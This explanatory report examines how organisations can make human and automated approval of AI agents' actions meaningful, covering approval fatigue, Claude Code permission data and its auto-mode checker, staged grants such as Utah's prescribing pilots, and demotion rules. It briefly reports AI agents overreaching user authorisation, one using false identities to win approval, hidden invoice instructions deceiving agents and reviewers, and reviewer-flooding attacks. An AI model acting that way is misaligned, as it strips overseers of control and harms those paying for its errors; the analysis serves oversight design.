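An office choosing key-holders should first consider who can put pressure on whom. Suppose that in the invented office the finance director reports to the mayor and the treasurer reports to the city council, so neither can order the other to sign. The payments manager, who usually requests the changes, should hold no key. Schrock likewise bars the person who starts a request from approving it. Rank matters even without direct orders. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, so the less senior key-holder should decide first.

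An independent key-holder adds little protection if they cannot judge the request. The third key could go to the city's information security officer, who understands what "payee write access" allows but not which suppliers are genuine. The treasurer knows more about the suppliers than about the software, so the two would probably seldom miss the same faults. But if only the security officer can recognise a dangerous permission, the pair catches 70% of such faults instead of the 91% that two effective checks would catch. Each key-holder needs to learn enough of the other's field to notice when something looks wrong.

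The hospital evidence favours blind review, in which each key-holder reads the original request and records a decision before seeing anyone else's. Cymek's 2024 experiments showed no clear advantage for it, but the supposed partner in them was nearly always right. By contrast, for high-value actions that people must approve in a set order, Schrock recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions, because whoever runs the approval software could otherwise describe the action differently to each person. The office can deal with both problems by giving all the key-holders the same fixed text and revealing their decisions only after everyone has recorded one.

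The office should also record who made each decision. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 Swiss cancer nurses, and about half agreed that a double-check means sharing responsibility. Forty-five percent said that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check, and 28% called the checks in their unit superficial. Only 15% admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30% said that some of their colleagues did. Individual feedback worked in Cymek's 2018 experiments and takes little effort. When a change goes wrong, the office can tell each key-holder what they personally missed, instead of telling both that the approval process failed.

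Finally, the office has to know that its key-holders are separate, real people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that used false identities to seek a person's approval. Schrock's draft rejects two approvals from the same device key, even under different names. It cannot detect one person who has enrolled two devices under two names, so somebody has to check identities before issuing keys. Schrock acknowledges that it also cannot prevent genuine key-holders from colluding. Split passwords do not solve the problem either, because combining the parts proves only that enough of them were present, not that separate people reviewed the request.

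### The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act (2024) requires approval by two people for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification. An example is software that identifies people by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

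The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This second exception could be large, since police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

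The Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two verifiers. The article requires separate verification but does not expressly require the second person to work without knowing the first's answer, so an organisation could perhaps comply with the kind of influenced check common in the children's hospital. Even with a blind check, both reviewers may make many of the same errors, because software tends to propose people who look alike, and the same resemblance may well fool both.

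### Whether an AI may hold a key

The EU rule, NIST's definition of dual authorisation and Schrock's draft all require human approvers. An AI reviewer is always reachable and can compare every request with the authorised baseline without getting tired. But an instruction hidden in an invoice might deceive both the paying agent and an AI reviewer built on the same model. And if the payments manager can edit the reviewer's settings, a rule requiring approval from one person and one AI lets the manager get any change through by persuading a single colleague.

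The invented office could let an AI reviewer object to a request without letting its approval count as a key. If two people pass 1% of bad requests and the AI independently stops half of those, 0.5% get through. A wrong objection wastes some of the office's time, but the AI could not approve a request in place of a person. The key-holders might still loaf, as Cymek cites research suggesting that people may also make less effort when they work with robots. They should therefore record their decisions before they see the AI's objections.

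## Keeping approval from becoming a reflex

Even a well-chosen key-holder can approve a bad request without reading it. Approval fatigue makes this likely when requests are frequent, similar and nearly always harmless, because the approver learns that reading rarely changes the answer. AI agents add to the problem by producing requests faster than anyone can read them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks. The agent might carry out that instruction through hundreds of actions within seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them.

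Suppose the invented accounts office pays the bills of every city department and receives 400 invoices a day, each of which a clerk must approve. At two minutes each, the reviews take 13.3 hours a day, more than one clerk can work. A clerk with only three hours has 27 seconds for each invoice, long enough to glance at the amount but probably not to open the original document. If the office sends the clerk just 20 invoices, two-minute reviews take 40 minutes, but the other 380 invoices are paid without a clerk's review. This is an improvement only if the rushed reviews were catching very little. Most of the evidence on how much rushed reviews catch comes from programmers, who may approve an agent's actions dozens or hundreds of times a day.

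### What Claude Code users approve

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts.

Most commands are harmless, so even someone who read every prompt would approve most of them, and the 97% does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design. Still, the gap is large, and users see the two kinds of request in different circumstances. They usually see a plan at the start, in ordinary language, when they have just been thinking about the task, whereas they see a command in the middle of the work, often in code, when they want the agent to get on with it.

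Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer that can delete files or send data elsewhere. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that runs Python", which is almost as broad because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

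Each of these rules is a scope approval that the user grants alone. Approval fatigue therefore weakens the review of single actions and also leads people to grant standing permissions to stop the requests, whether or not the agent has earned them.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To test whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

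Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while an automated checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how many commands the testers and the checker disagreed on, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

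A tester and the checker together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. A person who reads every prompt as a backup to such a checker may therefore add very little.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and do not show whether any one person became less careful. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

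Even early in the session, before its length could have tired them, about five testers in six approved a clearly dangerous command. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

The second possibility limits what the study can tell us. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, or less carefully when they have a deadline. Anthropic also sells the checker that came out ahead. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. It is much better evidence that an office cannot assume people have read the requests they approve. The checker's 89% is also incomplete on its own, since a checker that blocked everything would score 100%.

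### Why developers approve without reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about handling permission requests. Of those 107, who could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so actual attention is probably lower.

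The interviews partly explain this. One developer had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another, describing work due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything." A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. These responses are understandable, because reading each request takes time and rarely turns up anything wrong.

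Developers do save some attention for requests that look risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they were more careful when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. This is sensible if the requests that look risky are the ones that are dangerous.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and finds that problems with users' review of requests contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt told them too little, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. Public reports cannot establish how often review fails, but they do show that careful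 readers can miss a danger when the prompt leaves it out.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some software learns from a user's past choices and asks less often. If those choices came from fatigue, the software turns inattention into a standing permission. Suppose a clerk in the invented office has approved 30 invoices from one supplier, and the software offers to approve that supplier's invoices automatically from now on. The clerk should not be able to accept, because this would be a scope approval, which is for the finance director and the treasurer to give.

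### Replacing the approver with an automated checker

Claude Code's checker, auto mode, is an AI model that reviews potentially harmful actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person decides.

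Anthropic tested this version on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than its user authorised. The checker missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the checker in effect treated that action approval as a scope approval that also covered the new action.

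A stricter checker would have missed fewer overreaching actions but interrupted more often. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

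Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It argues mainly that the checker should be compared with a typical user, who does not read every prompt. Besides the tester study, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen which mode to use, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, which lets its agents work for longer without stopping. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

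In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation does not keep people safe. But Willison notes that the checker still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison would prefer to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

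A broader objection is that auto mode itself transfers authority to automation, because under the new default no person decides on most commands. Many users had probably already stopped reading the prompts, and for them the checker is an improvement. Users who did read each prompt lose a safeguard unless they switch back. Auto mode also suspends very broad standing rules, so commands that those rules let run unchecked now go through the checker.

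Relying on one checker also concentrates power. Tired users make their mistakes separately, but a flaw in the checker affects everyone who depends on it, and whoever writes its rules decides what counts as dangerous for all of them.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to argue that people who rarely do or check the work themselves gradually lose the ability to judge it. This leaves them least prepared for the unusual cases in which their judgment is needed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. In the invented office, each clerk could process a few invoices from scratch every week.

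The case for an automated checker is therefore strongest for routine actions, where the realistic alternative is a person who approves requests without reading them. It is much weaker for scope approvals, which are few enough for people to read properly. Scope approvals also depend on what somebody has agreed to, and the checker got that question wrong most often.

### Rules written in advance

People might also avoid fatigue by making their decisions once, before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass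 or reading private messages.

One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | AI model referred some actions | Wrote rules in advance |
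|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of prompted overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (margin of error 8.1 to 32.1 points), mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule is an escalation threshold, so it only postpones the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

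The "ask" rules may have been reasonable, since participants did not know what would come up that day, and their few "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But none of the tasks required the assistant to read private information, so a "never" rule there would have stopped all of that overreach without blocking any required action. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information.

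The trial does not explain why people approved more overreach after writing rules. Perhaps the rules made them feel protected, much as Sagan suggested that extra safeguards encourage people to take risks. The comparison is uneven because the rules group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan assigned the last participants to the rules group without randomising them. Among earlier participants, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points.

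Showing people fewer prompts evidently does not guarantee that they will read them. The group with rules saw far fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, yet approved a larger share of the overreach. Good detection is not enough either. The AI model in the second group referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half. If the invented office already knows that the agent should never email one supplier's bank details to another, it should block that action outright instead of relying on a clerk to refuse it each time.

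### Several signers and one false screen

Even a careful approver cannot catch a problem if the screen shows false information. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, during what its staff believed was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that several employees had to sign each transfer using wallet software from an outside supplier. Attackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea had tampered with what that software displayed. Bybit's chief executive, quoted in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*, said all the signers saw the correct address.

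*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) points out that the attackers did not break the cryptography behind the signatures. The signatures were valid, but they authorised something different from what the signers had read. More signers using the same screen would have made the same mistake. Better training could have helped Citibank's reviewers, who misunderstood software that was working correctly, but practice with the wallet software would not have shown Bybit's staff where the money was going.

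The Wilson Center suggests letting staff preview a transfer's real destination, checking the transaction outside the usual interface, and delaying large withdrawals. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to look at different evidence.

### Choosing which requests people see

Suppose clerks in the invented office rush through all 400 invoices and catch 14% of the false ones, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers. Suppose also that a clerk who spends two minutes on each of only 20 invoices catches 70% of the false ones in that group. The shorter queue catches more only if it contains more than a fifth of all the false invoices. Twenty invoices picked at random would contain about 5% of them, so the clerk would catch only about 3.5% of the total.

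The office should therefore choose the 20 by starting with invoices that involve new suppliers, changed bank details or amounts much larger than usual. It should also include a few random invoices so that a fraudster cannot count on an ordinary-looking one going unread. The software should still apply its limits to the other 380, and the office should still reconcile the bank statement the next morning.

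*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates the same trade-off with a computer simulation. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When that set number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent only 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Both rates are high because Turan chose difficult cases and the software sorting them was weak. The advantage of sending fewer actions follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation does not show that real people behave this way, but it does show that sending everything to a person is not automatically the cautious choice.

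An attacker could also tire the reviewer by surrounding one harmful request with many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks on AI agents' reviewers. If the clerk's queue suddenly grows from 20 requests to 200, the office should hold the payments and find out why before anyone approves them.

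### Writing requests that people can judge

A request should state what will happen if the clerk approves it, for example: "Pay $4,120 to Harlow Plumbing, at a bank account we have not used before. Its last three invoices were for about $400. We cannot cancel this payment once it is sent." The clerk learns almost nothing from "Execute payment batch item 0412." Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and how. Plain wording does not guarantee good decisions, since Yan's participants approved 40% of the overreach even when they saw a plain description of every action. But without plain wording, the clerk has to work out the consequences before judging them, which few people will do 20 times a day.

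The agent should not write this description. Ordinary software can take the amount from the payment instruction and the supplier's history from the city's records, and show them beside the original invoice. If the agent has misread $412.00 as $4,120, the clerk can then see that the invoice doesn't match. For the most important requests, the clerk could type in the amount from the invoice before seeing the agent's figure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording one's own view first because people are more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen.

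The office must also ensure that the payment it sends is the one the clerk approved. European payment rules require each payment's authorisation code to be specific to its amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes. This would stop the agent from altering a payment after approval, but it would not protect a clerk whose screen showed the wrong payee, as happened at Bybit. For a change to the agent's scope, the director could read the request in the office's approval software while the treasurer checked the proposed settings directly in the payment system.

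### Approving a plan instead of each step

People can review many related actions at once if the agent presents them as a plan. Each morning, the invented office's agent could propose a payment run, listing the number of payments, their total, any new suppliers and the largest differences from a normal day. A clerk would look closely at the unusual items before approving the run. South describes a similar arrangement in which a user approves an aim, such as booking travel for a conference, and software turns it into narrow permissions.

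Approval is useful only if it limits what the agent does next. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, though the agent may not follow its plan. In the invented office, the payment software should block any payment not on the approved list. One false invoice can also go unnoticed in a plan with 400 good ones, so the clerk needs to be able to remove an item without rejecting the whole run.

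For reversible work, the person can review the result instead of the plan. The filesystem proposed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the user can inspect them together and keep or discard them. It still requires the user's permission before the agent reads something sensitive, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. The office could let the agent reorganise a copy of its supplier records this way.

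### Giving approvers time to refuse

A good request still needs a reviewer who can refuse it without being penalized. If the office judges its clerks by how many invoices they clear, a clerk who stops to call a supplier will look slow. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and ensuring that reviewers do not benefit from approving an action. They also suggest breaks and rotation between tasks. With 20 requests a day, the invented office could give each of two clerks ten to review at a fixed time in the morning, when neither is handling anything else.

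Managers could watch for clerks whose reviews become much faster while their approval rate stays the same, or plant test requests to see what clerks catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a request open for two minutes without reading it. The office would do better to use the results to shorten the queue or rewrite the requests than to punish the clerk. A request that nobody has answered by the end of the day should remain unapproved, because releasing it automatically could let the agent get a payment through just because the clerks were busy.

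## Granting more authority in stages

Once an agent has paid small invoices without trouble for a few months, somebody will want it to do more. In the hypothetical accounts office, nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would justify a higher limit or a second account, so each request succeeded because the reason sounded good at the time. In a staged grant, the finance director and the treasurer agree on the stages and the evidence required for each before the agent starts the first one, when there is no backlog or good first month to influence their decision.

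### Writing the plan in advance

For each stage, the plan should state what the agent may do, what evidence would let it move on, who must sign, when the permission ends and what would send the agent back to an earlier stage. The table shows a plan the invented office could have written in January. The director and the treasurer must both sign every move forward.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Permission ends after | What sends it back |
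|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments under $1,000, which a clerk approves one by one | 600 payments in a row without an error | 3 months | Does not apply |
| 2 | Pay invoices under $1,000, all of which a clerk checks the next morning | Another 3,000 without an error | 6 months | One payment to the wrong party returns it to stage 1 |
| 3 | Pay the same invoices, while a clerk checks a weekly sample | None, because any wider scope needs a new plan | 12 months | One payment to the wrong party returns it to stage 1, and two wrong amounts in a month to stage 2 |

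At 60 invoices a day, stage 1 lasts at least 10 working days and stage 2 at least 50. Once the agent reaches the target, its managers may ask for the next stage, but promotion is not automatic. The count doesn't show whether the 600 invoices resemble future ones, so the director and the treasurer still have to examine them. No stage raises the agent's limit to $5,000, because a record of paying small bills is weak evidence about large ones.

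With an end date, the agent drops back to stage 2 after a year if the treasurer never reviews stage 3, instead of continuing by default. This works only if the clerks have time for the extra checking, which takes two hours a day at two minutes an invoice. An office that has given those hours to other work would struggle to find time for the checks, and will probably renew the permission whatever the evidence shows. The managers should therefore request a renewal at least a month early, with the latest error figures attached.

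### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a staged pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and prescribes from a short list of topical medicines, without the patient visiting a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI is now prescribing for some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

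The permission is a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), in which the state sets aside certain rules for Nolla for 12 months, and only for the service in the company's proposal. Utah had earlier made a similar contract with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The parties signed that contract, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), in October 2025, although "draft" is still in its title.

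| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew existing prescriptions for more than 170 drugs | Diagnose mild acne and start topical treatment |
| Physician approves in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
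| When the 12 months start | At signing | When the service opens to customers |

Utah's AI office considers starting a treatment a heavier responsibility than renewing one, yet Nolla's AI, which starts treatments, stops needing advance approval sooner than Doctronic's, which renews them. The difference in likely harm may explain this. A mistake with the blood thinners and heart medicines on Doctronic's list can kill, while a wrongly chosen acne cream usually does much less damage.

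The AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot grant an agreement unless the head of the agency that regulates the work also signs. For both pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The division and the AI office both belong to the Utah Department of Commerce, so they are less independent of each other than the director and treasurer in the invented office, who answer to different bosses.

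Utah's doctors held no approval key for the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the agreement late and calling for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Granting authority in stages had an advantage here, since the dispute arose while a doctor was still checking the AI's work. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

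The department's answer and the evidence for moving to the next stage both depend on those physicians reading what they approve. Doctronic's reports to Utah's AI office must include how often physicians agree with the AI, but approval fatigue could raise that rate without making the AI any safer. The physicians also work with the company whose product they are judging. The AI office says it verifies the key figures itself, but a stronger test would have some physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer.

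The original Doctronic agreement is also incomplete as a plan. It lists what to measure in each stage, including the agreement rate, but sets no score that the AI must reach. It also doesn't name a failure that would require the AI to get advance approval again, although Utah's AI office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The office now describes a stricter usual arrangement, in which a tool has to meet a numeric agreement rate and missing a benchmark "stops the advance".

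The state has tightened other terms. It could amend Doctronic's safety plan with written approval from the AI office's director, who had to consult the licensing division but didn't need its consent. Changes to the contract itself needed both sides' signatures. Every party must sign any change to Nolla's safety plan. Doctronic had to request any extension at least 30 days before its year ended. The AI office may now grant a pilot up to two 12-month extensions, each requiring a new decision.

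### What a clean record shows

Suppose physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 patients. The AI's true error rate could still be about 3%. An AI that gets 3% of cases wrong has a chance of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of getting through 100 cases without a mistake. Statisticians therefore say that the clean record rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. For n cases without an error, the highest rate that remains plausible is:

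1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3 divided by n, which is easier to remember.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A short clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An AI that makes a mistake in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making none in its first 100. If its makers can restart the count after each failure, it has about a 75% chance of passing within three attempts. After a failure, a plan should require a longer clean record and an explanation of what went wrong.

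The top row of the table shows why a total can mislead. At first, Doctronic's AI no longer needed advance approval after 250 prescriptions of any kind. If 245 of those had been for blood pressure and five for blood thinners, there would have been almost no evidence of how well it handled blood thinners. Utah has since required 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines and removed two drugs from the list. The invented office could likewise count payments separately for each bank account.

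A record with a few errors can still be useful. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That leaves four mismatches, and the true mismatch rate could be as high as about 1.8%. Some mismatches matter more than others, so the pilot also scores them for risk. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents Doctronic reported ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

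### Why the true error rate may be higher

The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but early cases are often easier. People who volunteer for an acne pilot may be young and otherwise healthy, and the invented office would probably start its agent on tidy invoices from longtime suppliers. Escalation also makes the record look better, because the agent passes awkward cases to a person and is judged only on the ones it keeps. The record still applies while the agent keeps escalating those cases, but not if the office later tells it to escalate less to save the clerks' time.

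Conditions also change after the count ends. Doctronic's study of video visits covered urgent care, not renewals, so it is little evidence of whether the AI would notice a patient's overdue blood test. Fraudsters may ignore an agent until its payment limit rises from $1,000 to $5,000. The developer may replace the underlying model, which raises the separate question of when a changed system needs new approval.

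Reviewers may also miss errors. If they catch only half, 100 cases with no detected errors rule out only true error rates above about 6%, twice the figure in the table. The problem gets worse when reviewers check only a sample. Suppose ten renewals in a month contain a serious mistake. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35%. Sampling can show that the overall error rate has stayed low, but it is a poor way to find a handful of dangerous cases.

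Rare and severe harms are the hardest to test for. To show that an AI causes a fatal reaction in fewer than one patient in 10,000, a pilot would need about 30,000 patients without a fatal reaction, and Utah's stages end long before that. It is therefore sensible to exclude uses that risk such harms from the grant rather than wait for evidence that can't exist yet. Every Utah prescribing pilot so far has excluded controlled substances, and the pilots have also excluded emergencies and unstable patients. Under its stated rule, the AI office becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo.

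### California's permits for driverless cars

California has approved driverless cars in stages for much longer, and it splits the decisions between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them.

| Step | What it allows | Who approves it |
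|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over | DMV |
| Testing without a driver | The car drives itself while staff monitor it remotely | DMV |
| Deployment | Public use, within stated areas, roads and conditions | DMV |
| Passenger pilot | Rides for the public, without fares | CPUC |
| Commercial service | Rides for a fare | CPUC |
| New areas or types of road | The existing service in more places | DMV for the driving, CPUC for the passenger service |

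One agency considers how the car drives, and the other also considers what happens to a passenger who is locked in, lost or ill with no driver to help. This difference makes them better key-holders than two offices that read the same file.

The steps can take years. Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018. The California Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023 and approved freeway driving in March 2024. Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the general public until November 2025.

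A year later, on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

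The state could act this narrowly because driving on freeways was a distinct part of what it had approved. It also acted before anyone was hurt, on evidence that the cars mishandled a situation that would eventually hurt someone. By contrast, the DMV acted against Cruise, a rival company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It suspended Cruise's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver, so in effect it returned to the first stage. A narrow restriction is suitable when the weakness is limited to one setting, but a broader one is suitable when the regulator no longer trusts what the company tells it.

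The invented office should grant each permission separately for the same reason. If the agent adds a fake supplier and pays it, the director can revoke its right to add payees but still let it pay the established ones. If the agent had a single "full payment access" permission, the director would have to either stop all its payments or accept the risk.

### Losing authority faster than gaining it

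In the invented plan, an agent needs 3,000 correct payments to move up from stage 2 but falls back after one wrong payment. The requirements are unequal because a serious failure is much stronger evidence of how reliable an agent is than a success. Suppose a good agent pays the wrong party once in 10,000 payments and a bad one once in 100. A correct payment hardly distinguishes them, because both get nearly all their payments right. A wrong payment is 100 times more likely to have come from the bad agent, and it would take about 460 correct payments in a row to cancel out that evidence.

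Leaving an agent's authority in place by mistake is also worse than dropping it a stage by mistake, because the agent may go on sending money to a thief, whereas an unnecessary drop wastes some of the clerks' time. Tomašev and colleagues observe that people's trust in automation can collapse after an unexpected error. A rule written beforehand therefore also protects a good agent from overreaction, by setting how far the office should cut the agent's authority and how the agent can earn it back.

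Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI with Empirical Characterization*, tested an automatic version of this rule. Their software gives an agent a readiness score at regular intervals, combining measures of trust, stability and risk that each run from 0 to 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score determines which of six levels of authority the agent's condition supports. To rise a level, the agent needs three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the boundary. If its score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, it falls immediately to whatever level the new score supports. This rule was compared with a symmetric one, which also waits for three readings before lowering the level.

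The evidence comes entirely from 100 simulated histories, with no real agent and no actual permissions attached to the levels. In each history, the agent's condition worsened for 20 intervals. When it worsened suddenly, the fast-falling rule left the agent with more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 intervals, compared with 9.8 under the symmetric rule.

When the same decline came gradually, the result reversed.

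| How the decline arrived | Intervals of excess authority, fast-falling rule | Intervals of excess authority, symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The rule detects only a drop of more than 0.10 between readings, so it misses a gradual decline of any size. An agent whose score falls by 0.09 at each reading goes from 0.60 to 0.15 in five readings. A score of 0.15 supports only the lowest level, but the agent keeps the authority it had at the start. A trigger that compares each new payment limit with the previous one instead of the baseline has the same flaw.

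The researchers suggest adding a second test that lowers the agent's level whenever its score is too low, however it got there. They have not tried this, but the logic is sound, and the invented plan includes a version of it. One wrong payee sends the agent back at once, and so do two wrong amounts in a month, which catches a slower decline.

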